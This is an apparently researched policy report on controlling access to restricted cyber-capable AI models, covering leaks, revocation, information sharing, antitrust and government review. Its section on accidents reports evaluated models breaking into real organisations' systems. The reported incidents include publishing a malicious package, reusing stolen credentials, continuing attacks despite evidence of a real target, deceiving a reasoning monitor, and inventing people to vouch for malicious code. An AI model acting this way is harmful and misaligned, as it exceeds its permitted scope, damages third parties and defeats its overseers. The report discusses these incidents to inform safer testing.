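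Vetting Glasswing applicants would not have stopped these people, because none of them applied. David Lindner, security chief at the firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen once thousands of employees at the recipient companies had access. He may be right about the numbers, but this leak came through one of Anthropic's own contractors, which a count of recipients would not include. Lindner also said that if a chat group could get in, China must already have done so. That is a guess, because the group's success shows only that the route was open for two weeks, and nobody has published evidence that anyone else used it.

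The most useful control here would have been to give the contractor an account without access to Mythos. OpenAI similarly requires suppliers that hold its data to give each user only the privileges the job needs and to review access at least quarterly. A quarterly review could easily miss a leak that lasts a fortnight, so alerts are needed too.

### Microsoft's early-warning programme

The closest precedent for sharing dangerous knowledge among rivals is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Microsoft gives early details of flaws in its products to security companies that compete with one another and with Microsoft's own security business. Members use the advance notice to write rules that block attacks on customers who have not yet installed the patch. When Microsoft (2008) announced the programme, attackers were sometimes releasing exploit code within hours of the company's monthly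 updates. MAPP started in October 2008 and had 65 members by July 2010, according to Microsoft (2010), which also announced that Adobe would share details of flaws in its products with them.

#### Conditions and tiers

A member must sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell products that actively protect Microsoft's customers, write its own protections instead of reselling someone else's, and show that it can keep the data secret. It must also tell Microsoft about any duty to report flaws to a third party. Firms that make attack tools, including penetration-testing tools, cannot join. Anthropic and OpenAI are more permissive on this point, since both have a tier meant for such work.

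| MAPP tier | Notice before the monthly update | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Firms whose governments require them to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Firms with no such duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced firms that share threat data |
| Validate | By invitation, timing unpublished | Trusted firms that test Microsoft's guidance |

Members of Microsoft's programme must send feedback on the data ten days after each monthly update. After thirty days, they must also report which flaws they built protections for and how those protections performed. Microsoft can suspend or expel a member that does not meet these requirements. An AI provider could adopt a similar rule, because a recipient that has used the model heavily for months but cannot show any repairs should explain why.

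#### The 2012 expulsion

On 13 March 2012, Microsoft patched a serious Windows flaw. Two days later it found public code that used the flaw to crash machines. Wee (2012), writing for Microsoft, acknowledged that the code seemed to match information the company had given MAPP members in confidence.

The researcher who found the flaw had reported it through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities. The initiative denied leaking it. The published code also contained markers used by Microsoft's security team, which SecurityWeek said pointed to someone inside MAPP. In May, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. Wee's *MAPP Update* (2012) said Microsoft had also strengthened its controls. Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* reported that Microsoft would not explain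 how it had identified DPTech or exactly what the firm had done.

The markers showed roughly where the code came from because Microsoft had written the code. An exploit that a recipient produces with Mythos has no such marker unless the provider adds one, and the recipient could probably remove it. Records of each account's use would be better evidence, but the provider won't have them for recipients with the most permissive access if it lets those recipients keep zero data retention.

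#### SharePoint and the limits on Chinese members

In July 2025, attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, compromised dozens of government agencies and companies, according to *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank. Microsoft blamed at least some of the attacks on Beijing, which denied involvement.

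Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* gives the dates that made people suspect a leak from MAPP. Microsoft told members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July. Some experts thought a rogue member was the most likely explanation. The timing suggests a leak, but attackers could also have found the flaws themselves. Microsoft would not discuss the state of its investigation.

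A member could have passed on the information without acting dishonestly. Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, companies must report flaws in their network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. If a Chinese member treated Microsoft's first notice as reportable, the ministry would have had it by 26 June, eleven days before the first known attack. Nobody has shown publicly that this happened. Unlike DPTech's leak, it would have come from a firm obeying its own country's law, so a check on the firm's honesty would find nothing wrong.

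Microsoft responded by restricting members in any country that makes them report vulnerabilities to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). About a dozen Chinese firms belonged to MAPP, according to Windows Central. They lost access to proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack, and were to get a general written description instead when the patch came out. Microsoft now gives such firms that description six hours before the patch, so a firm that takes the full 48 hours allowed for reporting will tell the government only after the patch is public.

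This is unfair to any of the dozen members that kept their word, and it delays protection for their customers. But it does not require Microsoft to prove which member leaked, which in 2012 took until May.

An AI provider can ask applicants the same question about reporting duties, but the six-hour limit is harder to copy. Microsoft decides when members learn of a flaw, whereas recipients of a restricted cyber model find flaws on their own schedule, often months before a patch exists. For recipients under a reporting law, the nearest equivalent is to share with them only the flaws found in their own code, or to give them no access.

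### Why a larger programme will probably leak

Suppose each recipient has a 0.5% chance of a leak in a given year. That figure is only an illustration. Each recipient then has a 99.5% chance of getting through the year without one. If leaks are independent, the chance that all n recipients do so is 0.995 multiplied by itself n times. For any yearly risk p, the chance of at least one leak is therefore:

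1 − (1 − p)^n

| Yearly risk per recipient | 50 recipients | 200 recipients | 1,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.25% | 12% | 39% | 92% |

Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in June. On these numbers, even if vetting halved the risk from each recipient, the larger programme would still be more likely to leak than the smaller one was. To bring the chance of a leak back to 22%, the provider would have to cut the risk per recipient to a quarter.

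MAPP offers a crude check on the 0.5%. If it had about 65 members throughout its first 17 years, it had one confirmed leak and one suspected leak in roughly 1,100 member-years. That is a yearly risk of 0.09% to 0.18% per member, which gives 200 recipients a 17% to 30% chance of at least one leak a year. These figures count only leaks that outsiders heard about. Glasswing had a leak on its first day, by a route that the formula covers only if n includes the provider's contractors.

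The formula's weakest assumption is that recipients leak independently. They share cloud companies, contractors and security software, and the group that attacked thirty AI companies in four days was counting on one method working against many of them. Shared weaknesses make leaks rarer than the formula predicts, but much larger. In the extreme case, where all 200 recipients depend on a single supplier with a 0.5% chance of failing, the chance of any leak would be 0.5% instead of 63%, but a failure would expose every recipient at once.

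If each of 200 recipients has a 0.5% chance of leaking the model in a given year, the provider should expect an average of one leak a year. If the provider takes two weeks to notice, as in April, outsiders have the model for about 14 days a year. Noticing within a day cuts that to about one day, the same reduction as making every recipient fourteen times less likely to leak. No vetting process is likely to reduce the risk that much, and the chance of avoiding leaks altogether falls as the programme grows.

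Cutting off a stolen account quickly does not recover what the thief obtained on the first day, so the provider also has to limit what one account can do. A daily usage cap suited to the recipient's work would stop a thief from scanning hundreds of programs overnight. Lower access tiers also limit the damage. A stolen Defense Access account, for example, would have been little use for the attack tasks in Anthropic's own test.

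### Accidents by authorised users

A recipient can also do harm without a leak or theft. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

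In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then worked out that the target was real and stopped.

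The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, and searched 141,006 test runs. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it was able to reach had noticed anything. A later search found a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but withdrew that judgement in September. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Members of the Cyber Verification Program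 use Mythos 5.1, so the problem is now smaller but still exists.

Even careful organisations can have accidents. AISI had one with Mythos 5, during an evaluation in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Its *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

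#### What recipients should do

At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out practices for outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Run tests in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and check the isolation before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision, and fix what it finds.
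- Make sure the task has a solution, since a model with an impossible task looks for other ways through.
- List the permitted targets and actions, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.
- Give a live monitor the same list, and have it end any run that strays.

Anthropic said it was preparing companion practices for partners that use Mythos 5. These will have to differ from the existing practices, because a penetration tester cannot disconnect the network that contains the target. The tester's firewall can instead allow connections only to addresses the client has approved. This restriction works however the model interprets its surroundings, so it is safer than relying on the model's instructions alone.

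The monitor should check the model's actions as well as its reasoning. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor, like the model, accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors detected the behaviour reliably.

Recipients, particularly those with zero data retention, need to keep their own logs, because Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old transcripts. They also need someone with the authority to stop a test at any hour, and a plan for notifying outsiders if a model breaks into their systems.

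### Withdrawing access

The provider and the recipient should agree in advance on which signs will start a removal procedure. Some signs suggest theft, such as a login from an unfamiliar place, a sudden jump in use at night, or a key that turns up in public code. Others suggest a problem with the recipient itself, such as targets outside its stated work, many rewordings of a blocked request, a new owner it did not disclose, or an attack in the wild that matches a flaw it found and never reported. Traffic that seems to come from other companies is also a warning sign. OpenAI forbids government members of its programme to resell access or pass other people's requests through their accounts.

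If a key looks stolen, the provider should suspend the account immediately and investigate afterwards, since an honest owner would also want it closed. If the recipient itself is the suspect, the evidence is usually more ambiguous, because permitted attacks look like criminal ones. OpenAI lists milder steps for such cases, such as stricter blocking, lower quotas, a fresh login and a move to a lower tier. These suit a single odd request. If there are signs of an attack on someone else's live system, full suspension is better even at the risk of a mistake, because a bank's red team can finish its test after a two-day interruption, while an exploit can't be taken back.

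Cancelling one key is rarely enough. Anthropic found that intruders create new credentials while inside a system to keep access after the victim replaces the old ones. The provider therefore has to cancel every key and session on the account, including any created since the breach began, and do the same at every cloud company the recipient uses to reach the model. It should then use whatever records exist to list the flaws the account had found, because the makers of the affected software need to know that a patch has become urgent.

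The provider should quickly tell other recipients that a leak has happened, when it began and what signs to look for in their own accounts. They don't need the suspect's name at that stage. Microsoft named DPTech once it had finished investigating, but in 2025, with no public finding against anyone, it declined to say which companies it had restricted. It is sensible for AI providers, too, to finish investigating before they name a company. Some of them sell security products, and naming a rival on suspicion could ruin an honest firm and help the provider's own sales.

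The same conflict of interest is the main reason to allow an appeal. Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* leaves membership decisions to the company's sole discretion. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, records that OpenAI's general usage policies let users appeal against a suspension. For a restricted cyber model, the reviewer should be someone who did not order the suspension and has no stake in the provider's security products. The recipient should see enough of the evidence to respond to it. It should stay suspended until the appeal is decided, so the provider should ensure a prompt decision. A firm whose access keys were stolen could return once it has shown how the thief got in and fixed the weakness, but a firm that deliberately passed on access should be permanently excluded.

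## Agreeing rules among competitors

A recipient can follow every security rule and still use the model, or what it learns through the programme, to gain an advantage over a rival. Providers designed vetting and monitoring to stop criminals and careless users, so these controls do little to stop an ordinary company from doing this.

### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic is in the most awkward position. It said it had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser by the time it launched Glasswing, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Launches ‘Project Glasswing’ to Stealthily Spot Cybersecurity Issues for Rivals*. Some of that software comes from its rivals Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's retention rules limit which employees can read a customer's conversations but don't cover what the company learns from its own scans of other firms' software.

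Amazon and Google are also large investors in Anthropic. Nobody has shown that this affected who got access, but a cloud company left off the list would have reason to ask whether it did. The big cloud companies also have a conflict of interest as distributors. For example, a security vendor that uses Mythos through Microsoft's cloud does that work on computers owned by a company that sells competing security products.

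Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a site run by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Glasswing gave incumbents such as Google and CrowdStrike an advantage over smaller competitors. Oracle and Meta were also missing from the launch, and Singh could not tell how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure.

These firms can now apply, and the head start lasted only months. But a business that changes its cloud supplier after a breach may not change back for years, so even a short lead in security can give a supplier a lasting commercial advantage.

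Security vendors can also use early access in their sales pitch. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, Cloudflare's security chief published an account in May of what Mythos Preview had done for the company, promised customers more, and invited other teams to compare notes. The post taught outsiders something about the model, but it was also good advertising. It would be hard to write a contract that allowed companies to share such information but stopped them from using it to advertise.

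A recipient can also install a copy of a rival's product on its own machines and search it for flaws. Reporting the flaws helps the rival's customers, but the timing can hurt the rival. In January 2015, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to patch it. Google had given Microsoft its usual 90 days to fix the flaw. Microsoft complained that its customers might suffer. Because the deadline was fixed, Google could at least show that it hadn't picked the date to embarrass a competitor.

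### What Glasswing members share

At first, Glasswing members could share less than the talk of a joint project suggested. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that partners had asked for confidentiality before they would share sensitive findings, partly because they feared attackers would target them. Anthropic wrote confidentiality into the agreements they signed, though it says Glasswing never had a separate non-disclosure agreement.

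Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected in a letter to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. In mid-May the company began telling partners that they could generally disclose their membership and share what they had found or built. They may share it with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, maintainers, the media or the public if they follow responsible disclosure norms.

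| Information | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| Methods and best practices | Members have shared these with one another since the first weeks |
| Search tools that Anthropic built for members | Trusted outside security teams can also request them |
| Flaws a member finds, and tools or code it develops | Whomever the member chooses, within disclosure norms |
| Prompts, source code and raw output | The member and, depending on its retention arrangement, Anthropic or a cloud company |

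Anthropic described this as a permission, which partners use "at their own discretion", in Babu's words. A member that finds a flaw in a library used by its main rival may warn the rival, but nothing in the announcement requires it to. The agreements aren't public, so some may be stricter.

Gottheimer was right about the original terms, but the partners' worry was also reasonable. A company won't describe an unpatched flaw to a group of competitors unless it knows who will hear about it. Banks have had to solve this problem for more than 25 years.

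### How banks warn one another

In May 1998, President Clinton signed a directive encouraging each critical industry to set up a centre where companies could share information about attacks. Financial firms launched theirs, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), in 1999. The non-profit checks whether applicants qualify and charges larger members higher dues, so small banks can afford to join and learn about attacks on large ones.

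A member can report an attack under its own name or anonymously. Anonymity matters because a bank that admits to a breach may lose customers to the banks it is warning. Anonymity would work less well for findings from a restricted cyber model. If only a few firms in an industry have the model, the others may guess which one found a subtle flaw, and a flaw in a firm's own product identifies that firm immediately. Anonymous reports are more useful for flaws in shared libraries, where the finder could be any of hundreds of users.

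FS-ISAC members label what they send with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of markings maintained by FIRST, the association of incident response teams. The current version has four colours, one with a stricter variant.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
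| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A bank that found a serious flaw in shared payment software might describe the exploit to a few engineers under RED and send a workaround under AMBER, so that firms that run systems for smaller banks could protect those banks. It could publish the details under CLEAR once a patch was available.

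The labels limit who sees the information but not what those people do with it. They are only a convention, although US law gives them some force. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, part of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, requires a company that receives threat information to obey any lawful restriction the sender places on it.

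#### Free-riding

Suppose a bank in a sharing group spends $5,000 of staff time writing up an attack, and the report saves each of the 200 other members $1,000. The other members save $200,000 in total, but the bank bears the whole cost and helps its competitors. Every member would rather receive reports than write them, and if they all act on this, no reports are shared.

The US government's automated service for exchanging threat data provides some evidence that this happens. In 2020, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general blamed the service's poor data quality partly on how few participants contributed any data. Banks may contribute more, since they pay for FS-ISAC and their security staff often know one another. But US banking regulators recommended in 2014 that banks take part, and a bank that joins to please its regulator has little reason to do more than read the alerts.

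The 2015 Act does nothing to discourage free-riding. Sharing information doesn't entitle a company to receive any in return, and a company faces no liability for not participating. The government can't make its own warnings to a company conditional on that company sharing information, according to the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*.

A provider has more leverage because it can make continued access depend on contributing, much as Microsoft requires feedback from members of its early-warning programme. It should count only reports that another member or a maintainer has confirmed as useful. Otherwise, members could meet a quota by using the models to generate trivial findings with little effort.

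### Sharing among AI developers

AI developers have their own body for this, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information about threats, worrying capabilities, and flaws in their models and safeguards.

Banned users can move to another company's model, and OpenAI believes malicious actors already spread their work across several models, accounts and platforms. In April it called for faster sharing of information through the Forum or a similar body, especially about attackers' tactics, their infrastructure and patterns of abuse. It also wants the US government to lead a real-time hub that would include cloud companies.

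If OpenAI tells Anthropic which servers a criminal used, Anthropic can look for the same servers in its own records. Agreeing to honour a shared list of rejected applicants would be more dangerous, because a security firm that one company refused by mistake would be refused by the other too. Providers should exchange evidence but make their own decisions about access.

### What competition law allows

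The main US antitrust rule here, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, issued in 2014 by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce the rule, tried to reassure companies that were afraid to share threat information with competitors. It explains that the agencies would normally apply the rule of reason, which means comparing competition with and without the agreement. They worry about exchanges that help companies raise prices together or cut output, quality or innovation. An attacker's internet address or a malware signature is unlikely to help companies do that.

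The agencies relied on a Justice Department letter from 2000 about the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that wanted energy companies to exchange best practices and information about vulnerabilities. The department had no objection as long as participants discussed only security, not prices, purchasing or future products, and did not recommend particular vendors.

Glasswing members exchange much the same two kinds of information, but they would find the conditions harder to meet because many of them sell software, whereas the energy companies mostly buy it. A chip maker that describes a flaw in an unreleased processor also reveals details of that processor. Advice about methods can easily become a recommendation for CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks, both of which may be in the discussion. The safest course is to share only flaws in released products and to describe techniques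 without naming commercial tools.

The 2014 statement also gives firms less assurance than it did. It draws on general guidelines from 2000 for collaboration between competitors. The Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew those guidelines in December 2024 because they no longer gave reliable guidance, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, a note from the law firm Wiley. In February 2026 the agencies asked whether new guidance should cover data sharing and "conditional dealing with competitors", among other topics. They were still working on the replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

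#### The 2015 exemption

The 2015 Act gives firmer protection. Competitors do not break antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or help one another against a threat. The Act defines indicators to include security vulnerabilities and methods of exploiting them, so the definition should cover most of what a restricted cyber model finds. The sender must remove personal information unrelated to the threat, and the recipient must protect what it receives.

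| What competitors do | Position in US law |
|---|---|
| Exchange a flaw or a workaround for defence | Exempt under the 2015 Act, and low risk under the 2014 statement if the Act lapses |
| Exchange prices, costs, customer lists or competitive plans | Outside the exemption, with serious antitrust risk |
| Agree which rivals to shut out | Outside the exemption, and possibly an illegal boycott |

The Act also leaves private contracts intact, so its exemption doesn't release a recipient from a promise to its provider to keep a finding secret. Only a change in the contracts could therefore fix what Gottheimer complained about.

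Congress has let the Act lapse several times. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that companies went without the Act's protection for six weeks before Congress restored it, and that it lapsed again for a few days around the end of January 2026. In September a stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

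Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, is the obstacle to a long renewal because he insists that it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill. The House introduced a stopgap spending bill on 8 December that includes another short extension, but Congress had not passed it when Matishak described it in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026).

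A lapse wouldn't make sharing illegal. Companies would fall back on the 2014 statement, and information they had shared before the expiry date would stay protected. But cautious lawyers might tell their clients to stop sharing until Congress acted, which would be too late for flaws that need fixing within a week.

#### The European Union

The EU has no equivalent exemption. Article 101 of its main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and exchanges of future prices or plans are among the clearest breaches. Two newer EU laws, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity and the DORA regulation for finance, encourage companies to share threat information, but companies are still expected to follow competition rules when they do. A group with American and European members should therefore share only technical facts, wherever its members are based, so that it never depends on an exemption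 that only some of them have.

#### Agreeing to hold back

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have sought much broader protection, approaching Congress and regulators about an exemption that would let them slow AI development together. The administration suspected them of trying to protect their own position. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the EU's top antitrust official has argued that competition itself reduces the risks of AI, while a US official wanted to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them.

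Two providers of restricted cyber models might want to agree that neither will release one without safeguards before a certain date. That would be an agreement to limit output, which carries far more antitrust risk than sharing a list of flaws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put a similar question to a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted the agencies to give guidance. One respondent pointed out that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

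In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. If providers jointly delay a model, a judge may likewise refuse to weigh the attacks they prevented against the competition they suppressed. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests. That seems right for sharing information about flaws and testing methods, but less so for agreeing release dates.

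### Is restricting a model an unlawful refusal to supply?

Singh argues that Glasswing is "clearly" a concerted action and that courts might treat it as a group refusal to deal with the firms outside it. Courts can condemn some such refusals without weighing the benefits. If the argument is right, a provider breaks the law by excluding some firms, which every access programme does.

The weak point in a boycott claim is the evidence that competitors made a collective decision. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic chose the recipients, in later cases after consulting the US government, and each recipient signed an agreement with Anthropic. A supplier that picks fifty customers has not organised a boycott merely because some of them compete. The claim would be much stronger if a launch partner had joined on condition that a particular rival stayed out, or if members had voted on newcomers,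 but no evidence of either has emerged.

An excluded firm could instead accuse Anthropic of abusing its market power, but US law usually lets a company choose its customers. The best-known exception involved a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen and stopped selling a joint lift ticket with its only rival. The company gave up profitable sales and had no good business reason for doing so. Anthropic had never supplied Mythos to the firms it left out, so it had no such arrangement to end, and it had an obvious security reason for caution. An excluded firm would also find it hard to show that Anthropic had a monopoly, because OpenAI was offering a competing model within weeks.

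EU law is somewhat more favourable to the excluded firm. The usual test for refusing access to data and digital infrastructure comes from Bronner, a 1998 case discussed by the law firm Bird & Bird (2025). A newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that the publisher would have to show that the service was indispensable, that refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the publisher, and that the rival had no objective justification for refusing.

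In 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the court relaxed the requirement to prove that access is indispensable. An excluded firm need not prove this if the dominant company built its platform for others to use. A firm refused access to Mythos could argue that Anthropic built it for others to use, but would still have to prove that Anthropic is dominant. The court also accepted that a threat to a platform's security can justify refusing access.

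The claim therefore looks weak in both places, and has become weaker since Anthropic opened its programme to applications and Moonshot published a comparable model. Singh is more persuasive about what members tell one another, because discussions at regular private meetings among the largest technology companies could move from security to product plans. Singh suggests asking the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the department expedited several of these letters for companies that wanted to cooperate on medical supplies. A letter doesn't stop the department from changing its mind or a private company from suing, but it costs little compared with an antitrust case. Several of the Chamber's experts also favoured this route.

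### Who should make the decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI make the final decisions about their own programmes, apart from what governments require. This is quick and is the safest arrangement under antitrust law, because a company acting alone isn't agreeing anything with a competitor. However, the provider has to decide on applications from its own competitors, and those it refuses have only the provider's word that security was the reason.

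Recipients could run the programme together, as banks do with FS-ISAC. They know which software everyone depends on and whether a proposed repair would break it, and they might trust one another with findings they wouldn't give to an AI company. But each of them gains if its competitors are left out. If a consortium voted on admissions, a lawsuit based on Singh's boycott theory, which is now speculative, would become plausible, even if the consortium had good reasons for excluding a firm.

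An independent body could instead admit anyone who meets published criteria. One of the Chamber's respondents thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law. An excluded firm could see which condition it had failed, and a foreign firm might trust the body's decision more than one made by a provider in San Francisco. The body would be slow, though, and a few months' delay could use up most of a model's head start. It would also need money, staff with security expertise and access to the provider's evidence of misuse.

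Recipients, the provider and an independent body can divide the work. Recipients are well placed to decide how they exchange findings and which shared code to examine first, since neither decision excludes anyone. The provider should make the first decision on access and be able to suspend an account immediately. An independent body could set the criteria for the lower tiers, where speed matters less because open models are already almost as capable. It could also hear disputes when an applicant competes with the provider. The body could start as a small panel funded by several providers, so that none of them controlled its budget.

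### The contract

Two rival cloud companies, Alder and Birch (both invented), use the same open-source library to decrypt customers' traffic, and both have access to a restricted cyber model. Alder's security team finds a flaw in the library that would let a stranger read customers' data, and Alder repairs its own servers within two days. If Alder then waits 30 days to tell the library's maintainers, Birch's customers stay exposed for four weeks longer than necessary, and Alder can advertise that its own customers were safe.

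The permitted-use clause should let Alder search its own code and any shared code it relies on. It could also let Alder examine software that Birch distributes, provided Alder reports its findings to Birch and uses them for nothing else. Singh would go further and stop recipients from using the model to improve their commercial products. That would be hard to enforce, because rewriting a fragile program often makes it both safer and easier to sell. A ban on exploiting knowledge of a rival's weaknesses is narrower and easier to check.

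Findings in Alder's private code should belong to Alder, and the provider should not reuse them in its own products. Ownership makes little sense for findings in the shared library, since Birch may find the same flaw with the same model. For shared code, both firms should have to report a confirmed flaw to the maintainers within a few days, with any fix they have written. Any embargo that follows should bind both firms equally. The confidentiality clause also needs an exception for urgent warnings, because the 2015 Act won't override the clause.

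If Birch shares details of an unpatched weakness, Alder's security engineers may need them, but its sales and product teams do not. The contract should name the people who may see such information and keep them out of pricing, sales and competing product design while the information remains secret. The provider needs the same separation between the employees who handle recipients' findings and those who sell its own security products. If a small company has one person doing all these jobs, it should receive a workaround without the details of the weakness.

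Neither company should mention the flaw publicly before a patch is available and the other has had a reasonable time to install it. After that, Alder may say that it found the flaw and which model it used. It shouldn't be able to advertise that it was protected while Birch was not, because that would give it a reason to prolong Birch's exposure.

An outside auditor can test most of this by comparing the dates on which Alder confirmed the flaw, repaired its own servers and told the maintainers. If Alder repaired its servers in two days but then waited 30 days to tell the maintainers, it would be in breach unless it had a good explanation. If Alder has zero data retention, the provider won't know when Alder confirmed the flaw, so the contract should require Alder to keep its own log. The auditor should tell the provider whether Alder complied, without passing on Alder's code.

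The duty to treat competitors equally falls mostly on the provider. It should give Alder and Birch new versions on the same day if they hold the same access tier, and put their applications through the same checks. If the provider finds the flaw itself, it should warn both at the same time, even if Alder invests in the provider or resells its models. The provider can vary prices with volume, but it shouldn't sell earlier warnings.

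If Birch then leaves to use another provider's model, it should keep its own findings and delete what other members told it in confidence, except what it needs to finish a repair. Its duty to keep unpatched flaws secret should last until they become public, or it could publish Alder's weaknesses as soon as it left. The provider should still warn Birch about flaws in the shared library, because Birch's customers are exposed to them whichever model the company uses.

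## What governments require, forbid and ask for

A contract between a provider and a recipient is of little use if a government stops the provider from supplying the model, as the US government did to Anthropic in June 2026. Governments also supervise some recipients, notably banks, and want the models for their own agencies. Officials who help decide which companies get a model can therefore have a conflict of interest, because they may want more access to it for the government.

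### The April objection

Project Glasswing had about 50 members in late April, when the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding roughly 70 more. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reasons, drawn from reporting by Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. Officials feared that a larger group would mean more misuse, and the unauthorised access earlier that month had strengthened that fear. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the model down for the government, where the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using it.

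Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. Even if it were, Anthropic could have reserved computing power for the NSA and given new members lower usage limits. The security objection was harder to answer, because going from 50 recipients to 120 raises the chance of at least one leak in a year from 22% to 45%, at the illustrative yearly risk of 0.5% per recipient used earlier.

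On 2 June, about five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it was adding some 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. The administration may have changed its mind because the new members included operators of power, water and healthcare systems. It was also about to give itself a formal say in such choices through an executive order on frontier models, which President Trump signed the same day, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

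### A voluntary review

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director uses a classified test of cyber abilities to help decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

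An earlier version would have given the government 90 days, according to Semafor. If a restricted model is five months ahead of open ones, a 30-day wait uses up a fifth of the other recipients' head start, and a 90-day wait would use up three fifths. The government can use the time to test the model and repair its own systems, but everyone else has to wait longer to benefit.

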